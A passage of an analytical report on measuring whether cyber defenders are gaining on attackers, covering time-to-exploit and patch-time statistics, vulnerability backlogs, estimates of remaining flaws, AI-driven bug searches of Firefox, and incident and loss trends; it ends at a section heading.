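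According to the site, its values fit an exponential decay curve. If the site groups flaws by year of disclosure, as its wording suggests, a steep decline can appear even when attackers don't change at all. Suppose attackers eventually use four of the flaws disclosed each year, after 10, 200, 1,000 and 2,000 days. At the start of 2026, an analyst sees all four delays for flaws disclosed in mid-2018, with a median of 600 days. For flaws disclosed in mid-2024, only the first two attacks have happened, so the median is 105 days. For mid-2025, only the first has happened, so the median is 10 days. Recent years will always look fast until their slow cases arrive. This effect probably doesn't account for the whole fall from 771 days to a few hours, but it makes the curve a poor basis for forecasts.

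The result also depends on which date the count starts from. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured when exploit code appears in a public archive, not when attackers use it. Of about 11,000 exploits, 14 percent came out before the patch. The Zero Day Clock cites a Palo Alto finding that 80 percent of public exploits appeared before the official advisory. Both figures can be true if official advisories often come out after patches.

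Figures for the most recent years vary just as widely. For 2024, Mandiant's average is −1 day, the Zero Day Clock's median is 4 hours, and ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) gives an average of 53 days. For 2026, ThreatCluster gives about 8 hours and Microsoft gives under 24 hours. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, gives 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) calls the VulnCheck figure a median, while CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) calls it an average.

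VulnCheck's number is higher partly because the company's coverage is broad. It logged 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in six months, nearly a third of them in content management systems, the software behind many websites. An analyst can compare VulnCheck's 2026 value with its 2025 value, but not with other organizations' values.

### Exploitation in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January to August. Greig (2026) reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740 over that period, and that attackers had exploited 141 of the 2026 flaws by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributes this second increase mainly to attackers who quickly develop exploits for disclosed flaws, and thinks they may be using AI to compare software versions before and after a patch.

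The monthly averages in Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing*, support Google's explanation. The last column subtracts the zero-days.

| | All newly exploited flaws | Zero-days | Remainder, mostly n-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10.5 a month | 8 | 2.5 |
| January–August 2026 | 18 a month | 11 | 7 |

First attacks on patched flaws nearly tripled, but this could raise the average time to exploit. If attackers use zero-days 20 days before the patch and n-days 10 days after it, the average is about −13 days with the 2025 mix of the two and −8 with the 2026 mix. Even if attackers also became twice as fast with n-days in 2026, the average would still rise, to about −10. An analyst who followed only the average would conclude that attackers had slowed down in a year when they used more flaws of both kinds.

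Not every tracker found such a large increase. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 8,539 new high-severity and critical flaws in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier, but the number of newly exploited ones held steady at about 40. VulnCheck found that roughly 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to its figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Both datasets end in June, only weeks after the main AI bug-hunting programs began.

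### How long repairs take

Estimates of repair time differ almost as much. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a study by the credit-rating company Moody's that used February 2026 data from the security-rating company Bitsight on flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Cobalt, which sells test attacks, tracks how fast its customers fix the flaws its testers find. Edgescan and Veracode sell tools that scan software for flaws, and Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches.

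| Company | Repair time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Median of 37 days | Serious flaws found in test attacks in 2024 |
| Verizon | Median of 43 days | Flaws that attackers are known to use |
| Edgescan | Mean of about 55 days | High-severity and critical flaws in web applications, 2025 |
| Moody's | Median of 87 days | Flaws that attackers are known to use |
| Veracode | Half-life of 243 days | Flaws in the applications it scans |

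The figures differ partly because the companies count different customers and different flaws. Cobalt's customers have paid somebody to find their flaws, so they probably care more about security than most, and they receive a report listing what to fix. Veracode's half-life is the time developers take to fix half of the flaws. Many of those flaws are presumably minor, and a sensible team would leave them for later.

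Much of the remaining difference between these figures comes from how they treat unfixed flaws. Suppose a hospital has ten flaws. It fixes four of them, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and the other six are still unfixed on day 100. The median for the four fixed flaws is 25 days. The median for all ten is more than 100 days, but its exact value isn't known yet. Taken literally, a "time to resolve" like Cobalt's covers only resolved flaws. The Moody's median includes unfixed flaws, because it is the time, about three months, after which half of the flaws remained unfixed.

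Verizon's figures show why a median patch time should be reported with the share of repairs completed. According to ThreatCluster, only 26 percent of organizations in the 2026 study fully patched the known exploited flaws, down from 38 percent. The median of 43 days probably describes those organizations much better than it describes the rest.

The trends also conflict. Healey and Jain report that the median in Cobalt's data fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37. Edgescan's average has moved between 48 and 76 days since 2018 with no clear trend, and Verizon's median has recently risen. Cobalt's customers may really have improved while other organizations did not, which would fit the pattern of a widening gap between a well-protected minority and the rest.

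Defenders don't seem to patch much faster when they know attackers are using a flaw. The Moody's median for flaws with no known exploitation was 107 days, only 20 days longer than for flaws known to be exploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching within three days when attackers are using a flaw and it is either exposed to the internet or could do serious damage.

### How a backlog hides behind a good average

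A team can report excellent repair times while its backlog grows. If 100 new flaws reach a company every week and its staff can fix 60, the backlog grows by 40 a week and reaches 2,080 after a year. The repair time the company reports depends on the order in which staff fix the flaws.

| | Newest and easiest first | Oldest first |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed per week | 60 | 60 |
| Open flaws after a year | 2,080 | 2,080 |
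| Time to fix the flaws closed that week | 5 days | about 146 days |
| Trend in that time | Flat | Rising |

Suppose a team receives 100 new flaws each week and has the staff to fix 60. If it picks easy new ones and fixes each in five days, it can report a five-day average indefinitely, because the average leaves out the 40 flaws it doesn't fix each week. Including open cases doesn't help here. The team fixes 60 percent of all flaws within a week, so the median and the half-life are also about five days. If the team fixed the oldest flaws first, its backlog would be the same size, but by the end of the year it would be fixing flaws that arrived almost 21 weeks earlier.

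In both cases, an analyst could see the problem from the number of open flaws and their ages. But a growing backlog isn't always dangerous. VulnCheck found that attackers had used about 1.4 percent of recently published vulnerabilities. If the same share applied here and the staff had chosen what to fix without regard to danger, attackers would use about 29 of the 2,080 open flaws. If the staff could reliably identify the one or two dangerous flaws each week and fix those first, the backlog could grow with little harm. An analyst therefore needs to track the number of open flaws that attackers are using and can reach each month.

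### Project Glasswing

In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, discovery sped up but repair didn't. *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (Montenegro, 2026) reports that about a month after the project's launch in April 2026, software maintainers had patched 75 of 530 reported flaws, or 14 percent. A typical serious flaw took about two weeks to patch, but as in the backlog example, that short repair time covers only the finished cases, and the large majority were unfinished.

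That early count was somewhat unfair to the maintainers, since many reports may have been less than two weeks old. The latest count, which the analyst quoted earlier put at 217 fixed flaws seven months after the launch, is harder to excuse. If the two counts are comparable, maintainers fixed 142 more flaws in about six months, or about 24 a month. At that pace, they would need about another year to fix the original 530 alone.

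The share of flaws fixed depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic opened a public ledger in May and announced that its model had produced 23,019 findings. The Next Web reports that VulnCheck checked the ledger in July and found it unchanged, with 1,611 entries. The 217 recorded fixes are 13 percent of those entries and less than 1 percent of the findings. Dividing by all findings probably understates the share fixed, because some findings are not real flaws, although an independent assessment of one subset confirmed about 91 percent. Maintainers may also have fixed flaws that the public record doesn't show as fixed.

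So far the delay has done little visible harm. By July, 126 ledger entries had received public CVE numbers, and attackers had used one of them. But more than 150 findings had passed the deadline after which Anthropic's policy calls for disclosure. Publishing them before they are patched would show attackers where to look, and keeping them secret works only until someone else finds them.

Keeping the details of a flaw secret may now delay attackers only briefly. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. Madhavapeddy had heard roughly what an unpublished flaw was about, and his AI agents were able to work out the exploit from that hint before the public patch came out. If attackers can do the same, maintainers have to treat a leaked hint almost as urgently as a published exploit.

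### Are attackers faster, or in a hurry?

Healey and Jain see the fall in time to exploitation from 63 days to 5 as a hopeful sign. If companies patch more quickly, attackers can't keep using the same flaws year after year, so they have to strike soon after disclosure or find new ones. In that case, exploitation is faster because defenders have made attackers' work harder.

The Zero Day Clock, by contrast, describes the same movement as a collapse, because attackers can turn a patch into an exploit faster than organizations can install the patch. xm4ch1ne overlays Mandiant's falling line on Edgescan's flat one and concludes that attackers have had the advantage since the lines crossed in about 2020.

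Subtracting the published average time to attack from the average repair time can give opposite results, depending on whose repair times are used. If Edgescan's repair time was about 55 days in 2018, as it was in 2025, the apparent exposure window grew from −8 days (55 − 63) to 62 (55 + 7), which would mean defenders are losing badly. With Cobalt's repair times, it shrank from 49 days (112 − 63) to 38 (37 + 1) in 2024, which would mean they are gaining. Neither calculation is sound, because the repair times and the attack dates come from different flaws at different organizations.

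Both sides also rely on an average that fell largely for other reasons. Mandiant's n-day figures give little support to the idea that attackers were working faster by 2023, whether from pressure or skill. The evidence that better tools are speeding up attacks is stronger for 2026. Google's count of newly exploited n-days rose sharply, and an AI model can now turn many patches into working exploits. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google also discovered an AI framework designed to do this. The discovery shows that somebody is automating the work, but not how many attacks have resulted.

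Both readings can also be true, for different defenders. Suppose a bank installs patches after 2 days and a clinic after 30. If the first attack comes 63 days after the patch is released, both are safe. If it comes after 5 days, the bank has still patched three days before the attack, but the clinic has an exposure window of 25 days. Attackers may well be hurrying because organizations like the bank patch quickly, which lengthens the exposure window for clinics.

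The most useful evidence would be exposure windows for the same flaws at the same organizations, grouped by organization size. If Healey and Jain are right, the share of organizations that patch before the first attack should rise even as attacks come sooner. That share should fall if defenders are losing their lead over attackers, probably first among small organizations.

Healey and Jain expect the average age of the flaws used in attacks to decline as patching improves. That average could also fall because attackers add new flaws to the old ones, so analysts should also count successful attacks that use flaws more than a year old. A falling count would suggest that old flaws are becoming less useful to attackers, while a steady count alongside more early attacks would mean that attackers have added new flaws without losing the old ones.

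Comparing products that update themselves with products that owners seldom patch could help explain why time to exploit is falling. If fast patching forces attackers to hurry, time to exploit should fall most for browsers and phones, where patches spread within days. If attackers simply have better tools, it should fall just as much for firewalls and hospital equipment that owners seldom patch. Google probably has many of the attack dates, and companies like Bitsight have many of the repair dates.

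## How many vulnerabilities are left to find

Repair times cover only known flaws. The flaws that nobody has yet found and fixed are a system's residual stock, and attackers with better search tools can find and exploit them no matter how quickly defenders install patches.

After Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox, the browser's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said that defenders can "finally find them all," according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. If he is right, searching for flaws could lead to lasting security, but the gains would be temporary if developers add flaws as fast as others remove them, or if every better tool finds flaws that earlier tools missed.

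### Old flaws, new flaws and repairs

The residual stock changes by simple addition:

flaws left next year = flaws left this year + new flaws − repairs

Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws. Each year its developers find and repair 20 percent of them and add 100 new ones. In the first year they repair 200 and add 100, which leaves 900. In the second they repair 180 and add 100, which leaves 820. The decline slows as flaws become scarcer, and it stops at 500, where the 100 repairs a year equal the 100 new flaws. In general, the number of undiscovered flaws settles at the number added per year divided by the share repaired per year.

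| | New flaws per year | Share repaired per year | Stock settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 20% | 500 |
| Better searching | 100 | 40% | 250 |
| Safer new code | 50 | 20% | 250 |
| Both | 50 | 40% | 125 |

The number of flaws at the start doesn't affect how many remain in the long run. A single search could remove 900 of the 1,000 flaws, but if the developers then went back to repairing 20 percent a year, the number would climb from 100 toward 500. Holley can therefore be right that flaws are finite even if defenders always have more to find.

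Mozilla intends to work on new flaws as well as old ones. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes plans to have AI scan each code change as developers submit it, which would catch some flaws before they reach users.

AI could also add vulnerabilities, because it now writes so much code. Aspen Digital cites a Veracode study of 100 language models, which introduced a vulnerability in 45 percent of coding tasks on average. For reasoning models from late 2025, the figure was 30 percent. Today's models may do much better, but a company that produces three times as much code with AI needs two-thirds fewer flaws per line to keep the number of new flaws steady.

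### Is the stock shrinking?

If searchers are using up a fixed stock of flaws, they should find fewer as a program ages. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), looked for this decline in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities and found little sign of it. The study counted the flaws reported in four programs in each quarter after release, for totals of 111 in Windows NT 4.0, 106 in Solaris 2.5.1, 51 in Red Hat Linux 7.0 and 39 in FreeBSD 4.0. Reports for the last three declined slightly, but too weakly to rule out chance. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

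To make the best case for depletion, Rescorla then fitted a curve to all 1,391 usable flaws and ignored biases that make old flaws look scarcer than they are. The curve implies that searchers find half of the flaws in about 2.8 years, though the paper itself gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.

Slow depletion led Rescorla to doubt that publishing flaws does any good. If *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw, publishing it reduces the expected damage only when

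*p* × (damage from secret attacks + damage from public attacks) > damage from public attacks

Public attacks happen after a flaw is announced, while many users still haven't installed the patch. If *p*, the chance that attackers would have found the flaw on their own, is 10 percent, publication is justified only if secret attacks would do more than nine times as much damage as public ones. If the stock of flaws is nearly inexhaustible, *p* is close to zero, and publishing mostly reveals flaws that attackers would never have found.

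*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) reached a more hopeful result with better data. The catalogue that Rescorla used often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, which made old flaws look new. Ozment and Schechter traced each flaw through the source code of OpenBSD, whose developers have long prioritized security. Of 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 had been there from the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

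They also tried seven statistical models of how software becomes more reliable, and one fit the data acceptably. It estimated that searchers had found 67.6 percent of the original flaws, which would leave about 42 flaws. The expected wait for the next report had grown from 20 days to 42 days. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, an earlier paper by Ozment, had suggested that flaws were running out faster, but Ozment later added a note telling readers to use the newer, slower estimate.

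The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla's samples were so small that they could have missed a moderate decline, and OpenBSD's developers searched their own code unusually hard. Neither study could measure how much effort people put into searching for vulnerabilities. If half the researchers who examined OpenBSD had moved to other software, reports might have halved even if many flaws remained.

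Search effort can change a lot. In 2014 a flaw called Heartbleed drew attention to OpenSSL, the free code that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016 developers were changing the code three times as often and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. It concludes that a project may have few known flaws only because nobody has looked very hard. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found something similar at Mozilla, where the number of people submitting security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so a count of fixes partly reflects how many people were working on them.

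*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, follows OpenBSD until 2020 and adds Firefox from 2011. In their data, people found about 20 flaws a year in OpenBSD up to 2005 and about 8 a year after that. They estimated the number of flaws remaining on any past date by counting those that were in the software then but weren't patched until later. By this measure, the number was falling in both programs, although new code wasn't necessarily safer than old code.

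This method makes recent years look too safe, because it leaves out flaws that nobody had found by the end of the study. Mozilla's 2026 searches found a 15-year-old flaw and a 20-year-old one. Both were in Firefox for all or nearly all of the years that Shi and colleagues examined, but neither could appear in their count. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

### Finding the same flaw twice

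Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works for software flaws. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws and a second team, working independently, finds 80, including 20 that the first team also found. The second team has found 20 of the first team's 100, or a fifth. If it found a fifth of all flaws, its 80 imply a total of 400:

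estimated total = 100 × 80 ÷ 20 = 400

Together the teams have found 160 different flaws, so about 240 remain. Luck alone makes the total uncertain by about 125 either way.

The larger danger is that the two searches aren't independent. In the following table, the program actually contains 400 flaws, and the teams again find 100 and 80.

| How the searches are related | Expected overlap | Estimated total |
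|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 400 |
| Both teams' tools can detect only the same 200 flaws | 40 | 200 |
| The second search finds nothing the first one missed | 80 | 100 |
| The teams search different halves of the program | 0 | None |

Teams with similar AI tools will therefore underestimate how many flaws are left. In the third case, they would estimate that none remained when there were 300. The method also fails if developers repair the flaws the first team found before the second team starts, because the second team can't find them again.

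People have long disagreed about how much searches overlap. On a mailing list in 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla that long experience suggested different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

In 2017, the research institute RAND published some of the best-known evidence, a study of about 200 zero-day exploits from a private source. According to Falco's *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, the flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, and the chance that someone else had found and disclosed a given flaw after one year was only about 5.7 percent. If that chance were the same every year, the exploits would last about 17 years on average. The chance must therefore rise as a flaw ages, or many of the exploits must have stopped working for another reason, such as a rewrite of the vulnerable code.

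Researchers can use a rediscovery rate to estimate roughly how many vulnerabilities there are to find. If researchers disclose 57 flaws in a product each year and have a 5.7 percent chance of finding any particular one, the product had about 1,000 flaws to find. This estimate would be too high if exploit developers prefer obscure flaws, which outsiders are less likely to find than ordinary ones.

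There is still little data from the AI era. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes Codex Security, a tool for finding and fixing flaws. The tool independently identified code patterns matching four of six vulnerabilities that the developers of dnsmasq, a small networking program, later fixed.

The two-in-three rate isn't comparable with RAND's much lower figure, which is the chance of a public disclosure within a year. Even a properly measured rise in the rate could have two explanations. Searchers may be finding the same flaws because few are left, which is good news once developers repair them. Or they may be using the same few AI models, which can keep finding the same flaws while missing thousands of others. A team with very different methods could help to show which explanation is right. If most of the flaws it finds are new, many are still left.

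### The chance that more testing finds something new

A fuzzer can run for weeks without finding another flaw. To help testers decide when to stop, the computer scientist Marcel Böhme adapted a method that ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see:

chance that the next test shows something new ≈ behaviors seen exactly once ÷ number of tests

If a fuzzer has run 10 million tests and observed 40 behaviors only once each, the chance that the next test shows a new behavior is about 4 in a million. The estimate uses behaviors seen only once because, when there are many of them, the fuzzer has probably missed many other rare behaviors. Since a new flaw would normally show up as a new behavior, the estimate is also a rough upper limit on the chance that the next test exposes a flaw. It can be useful even when the fuzzer has found no flaws.

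However, the estimate applies only to more tests of the same kind. It is harder to apply to fuzzers that learn from earlier results, because their chance of a discovery changes as they run. It also doesn't cover an attacker who reads the code and works out where it might fail, who may have a good chance of finding a vulnerability even when fuzzing is very unlikely to.

Mozilla describes a bug in how Firefox draws tables that fuzzers had missed for years. Triggering it takes a table with more than 65,535 rows and one unusual setting, a combination random inputs will hardly ever produce. An AI model found the bug and wrote a very short test that demonstrates it. Before then, a Böhme estimate could have been right about what more fuzzing would find and still have badly misled readers about what attackers could find.

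### Removing whole classes of flaw

Developers can also make some kinds of flaw impossible. Memory-safety flaws, for example, let an attacker read or change parts of a computer's memory that a program should never access. The older programming languages C and C++ allow these flaws, while newer ones such as Rust prevent most of them. According to Aspen Digital, memory-safety flaws typically make up about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixes each year.

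Android provides the best long-term evidence. By Google's count, memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and below 20 percent in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share didn't fall only because other flaws became more common. Google did this mainly by writing new code in safer languages rather than rewriting old code. This cut the number of new flaws, while ordinary searching and repair reduced the stock of old ones.

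This is stronger evidence of lasting security than a drop in the total number of reports. An attacker can't find a memory flaw in code where the language prevents it, however good their AI tools or large their budget. But Rust doesn't stop a programmer from forgetting to check a password, and programmers can switch off some of its protections. Attackers may turn to the remaining kinds of flaw, so analysts need to track whether those become more common in real attacks.

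Firefox is a smaller example that includes a test against a strong attacker. Researchers had escaped several times from Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code, by tampering with templates that other parts of the browser rely on. Mozilla locked the templates instead of repairing each case separately. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they saw many attempts to use this route that the new design had stopped. The engineers therefore knew why the attacks had failed, which they couldn't have learned from a falling count of flaws. The same round of searches found a way around a different Firefox barrier through a gap in its checks, so a barrier can itself contain flaws.

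Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In 2009 researchers completed such a proof for the core of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. If the proof's assumptions hold, that code has none of the common memory errors and always follows its specification.

The original proof depended on the assumption that the processor and the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, worked correctly. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a group of attacks that steal secrets by exploiting how processors speed up their work, which a proof about C code doesn't cover. A specification can also leave out something important, and the proof doesn't cover unverified programs running on top of the kernel. Verification can therefore reduce one kind of residual stock to zero in a small, critical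 component. To judge how much safer that makes a clinic, an analyst would have to know how many of its attackers' usual routes pass through that component.

### Repeated searches of Firefox

Firefox is the best current test of whether the vulnerabilities in a large program are running out, because several AI models have searched it in less than a year.

| When reported, in 2026 | Model | New flaws | High-severity flaws |
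|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 14 |
| April | Mythos Preview | 271 | 180 |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 | 81 |

Anthropic reports that the first search took two weeks. The April figures come from Mozilla, and the November figures come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), which describes GPT-6 Cyber as a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work.

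The second search found 12 times as many flaws as the first, even though Mozilla had fixed the first batch. Most of these flaws were already in Firefox during the first search. The second search found more because Mythos Preview was a stronger model and Mozilla had built a better system for directing models and checking their results. The first search had measured only what Opus 4.6 could find, which was a small part of what was there. The maintainer of radare2 had a similar experience with two successive AI searches.

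The fall from 180 high-severity flaws to 81 looks more like depletion. A standard way to estimate the original total from such a fall is to assume that both searches find the same share of the flaws present. If a search finds 100 flaws, and an identical search after repairs finds 75, each found a quarter of the flaws present, so the program started with 400. The same calculation here gives about 327 high-severity flaws in April and 66 left in November.

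Those numbers aren't reliable, because the searches were far from identical. For the first two searches, which found 14 and 180 high-severity flaws, the calculation gives a negative number of flaws. The two companies may have used very different amounts of computing and examined different parts of the browser. Between the two companies' searches, Mozilla kept running its own AI searches, which presumably removed many flaws that GPT-6 Cyber would have found, and its developers kept adding code.

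It is sobering, for the same reason, that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox after more than six months of intensive searching and repair. In 2025, Mozilla fixed an average of only 21.5 security bugs a month, including minor ones, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Knowing when the 81 flaws were introduced would help explain why there were so many. If most were already in Firefox in April, earlier searches missed a lot, but if most were added later, developers are still introducing serious flaws quickly.

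OpenAI also showed that 30 bugs Mozilla already knew about were more serious than Mozilla had thought. With a full count of the known, unfixed bugs that GPT-6 Cyber found, Mozilla could make a capture-recapture estimate. The 30 aren't enough for this because they leave out any known bugs that GPT-6 Cyber found but whose severity rating didn't change.

Mozilla's published totals are even harder to compare. Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) reported 76 flaws in late September, and a month later TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reported 167 fixes in one release. But Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) explains that Mozilla has begun publishing a separate advisory for each memory-safety flaw it finds internally, instead of grouping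 them. In Firefox 150, three catalogue entries covered 316 bugs. Mozilla has also released new versions more often since September, which spreads its fixes over more releases.

A count of flaws also doesn't measure how many attacks are possible. Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity when it causes certain kinds of crash, without checking whether anyone could build an exploit from it. An attacker usually needs one flaw to run code inside the browser's sandbox and another to get out. If Firefox had 100 flaws of the first kind and none of the second, this kind of attack would be impossible. Analysts should therefore estimate the number of remaining flaws separately for each layer of defense, since fixing every flaw in one layer may be enough to stop these attacks.

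Mozilla wrote in May that it hadn't yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws, and the November results support that. A better test would run two searches on every release, each with a fixed budget. One search would use the same old model every time, and the other would use the strongest model available.

| Old model finds | Strongest model finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer each time | Fewer each time | The stock is shrinking, even for strong attackers |
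| Fewer each time | As many or more | The easy flaws are running out, but harder ones remain |
| As many each time | As many or more | Developers are adding flaws as fast as they repair them |

The first result would be the most encouraging, especially if the strongest model kept improving. But it would apply only to Firefox, where more than 100 people contributed code to the April repairs. Everyone who updates the browser benefits from that work, including a rural clinic. The clinic's old scanner, however, may run software that only attackers are searching for vulnerabilities, and the number left in it could stay the same for as long as the scanner is in use.

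## System-wide indicators of attacks and losses

Even if Mozilla fixed every flaw in Firefox, criminals could still rob clinics using stolen passwords, so securing one product doesn't show that defenders are gaining across a whole domain. To judge that, Healey and Jain ask what defenders would expect to see if the advantage were shifting to them, then check each expectation against published data.

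| Area | What should happen if defenders are gaining |
|---|---|
| Threat: how hard attackers have to work | Attackers give up easy methods, such as logging in with stolen passwords, for harder ones. Defenders find intruders sooner. Zero-days become more expensive. Criminals' profits fall. |
| Vulnerability: how weak the systems are | Flaws become less severe and harder to exploit. Attackers can no longer rely on old ones. |
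| Consequence: how much harm attacks do | Incidents, losses, catastrophes and deaths all decline. |

Healey and Jain use figures that security companies, insurers and the FBI already publish. None of these organizations knows of every attack, but the trend in their figures can still be accurate if each source misses about the same share of attacks every year. Comparing independent sources helps when that share changes. Mandiant might report faster detection one year because its new customers were more careful, but that wouldn't explain the same improvement in Verizon's data, which come from other organizations.

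### Faster detection and fewer major flaws

Intruders often stay in a network for weeks to explore it and steal data. In 2011 the organizations that Mandiant investigated typically took more than 400 days to detect and remove intruders, but by 2025 this had fallen to about a dozen days. Healey and Jain report that Verizon and SecureWorks also found large declines, while IBM found a much smaller one.

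Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, had suggested that the spread of ransomware could explain the fall in average detection times. Ransomware gangs lock up a victim's files and demand money, so they have to announce themselves. As ransomware becomes more common, the average falls even if defenders get no better at finding intruders. This would affect every company's data at once, so agreement between sources can't rule it out. Healey and Jain reply that detection times have improved even after accounting for ransomware.

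The median time to detect an intrusion rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans hired as remote IT workers, because the median in both kinds of case was 122 days. But detection times cover only the intruders somebody finds, so the median can rise when security improves and defenders catch spies who have been hiding for a year. The share of organizations that discovered the intrusion themselves also rose, from 43 to 52 percent, which is consistent with improved security.

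Attackers can also switch methods without attacks becoming any harder for them. Mandiant found that email phishing fell from 14 to 6 percent of initial break-ins, but phishing by telephone rose to 11 percent. An analyst who tracked only email phishing would have reported a clear gain for defense.

Evidence on criminal groups' profits and numbers is also mixed. Healey and Jain expect better defense to reduce profits and drive small groups out of business. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that ransomware revenue fell by 35 percent in 2024 even though the number of victims was near a record. But in 2026 IBM reported 49 percent more active ransomware and extortion groups than a year earlier, and about 12 percent more publicly named victims. The number of groups may have grown because police broke large gangs into smaller ones, or because better tools made it easier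 for newcomers to start.

Software itself seems to have improved. The share of applications scanned by Veracode that had none of the flaws on a standard list of the ten most critical web risks rose from 23 percent in 2010 to 32 percent in 2020 and 52 percent in 2025. However, the number of applications with such flaws may have risen too. Their share fell from 68 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in 2025, so their number rose if the total number of applications grew by more than about 42 percent.

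The 2026 update from Aspen Digital argues that growth probably hasn't canceled the gains. Much more insecure software should have increased the number of flaws that attackers exploit, the update reasons, and that number had been flat or falling. This argument is now weaker because Google's count of newly exploited flaws rose sharply in 2026.

The update also found that repair times had improved 4 percent over the previous year and that flaws in third-party, open-source packages had fallen 11 percent. But the share of applications with flaws left unfixed for more than a year rose from 42 to 49 percent. Aspen Digital attributes much of the backlog to companies assigning engineers to new features instead of repairs.

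### More incidents and larger losses

If attackers have a harder time and software has fewer major flaws, harm should eventually fall, but most of the data show it rising. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) analyzed more than 150,000 publicly known incidents and adjusted the losses for inflation.

| | 2008 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents per quarter | about 450 | about 3,000 | about 6.5 times |
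| Chance that a firm has an incident within a year | 2.5% | 9.3% | 3.7 times |
| Median loss per incident | $190,000 | $2.9 million | 15 times |
| Median loss as a share of revenue | 0.08% | 0.65% | 8 times |

The 9.3 percent figure is too high for an ordinary firm because the researchers divided by the number of organizations in their database, which contains only organizations that have had an incident. Nobody knows how many organizations exist worldwide, and the researchers chose this cautious estimate for firms planning their own security. The upward trend may still be right.

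The median loss is even less certain, because most incidents in the database have no loss figure. The $2.9 million comes from a trend line. Elsewhere in the same study, the Cyentia Institute gives a median of $950,000 for losses recorded in 2024, which would make the increase since 2008 fivefold instead of fifteenfold. For incidents that the news-monitoring service Feedly found in the same year, the median was $28.5 million, presumably because journalists mostly cover big losses.

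Insurance claims are a useful check, since they include many losses that never make the news. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) examined about 70,000 American claims. The median loss rose by 80 percent between 2019 and 2024, to about $110,000. Prices rose by 23 percent, so the real increase was about 46 percent, or 8 percent a year. The Cyentia Institute's trend line also shows losses growing, but faster, at about 19 percent a year over its longer period.

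Verizon's figures leave out claims on which the insurer paid nothing, usually because the loss was smaller than the deductible, the part the customer has to cover. If insurers raised their deductibles, small losses would drop out of the data and the median would rise, even if breaches cost the same.

Criminal revenue is a poor measure of harm because victims can lose more while attackers earn less. According to Verizon, extortion payments fell from 25 percent of known losses in 2021 to 15 percent in 2024. Business interruption, which includes lost sales while systems are down, rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024. A hospital that refuses to pay a ransom denies the gang income but may have to close its operating rooms for a month.

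Loss data also arrive too late to show how AI has changed the balance. Verizon left 2025 out of its yearly comparisons because insurers hadn't yet settled 60 percent of that year's claims. In July 2026, IBM reported that one in four malicious breaches involved AI and that these breaches cost companies an average of $6 million each. Those figures don't establish how many of these breaches would have happened without AI.

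### Why incident counts can mislead

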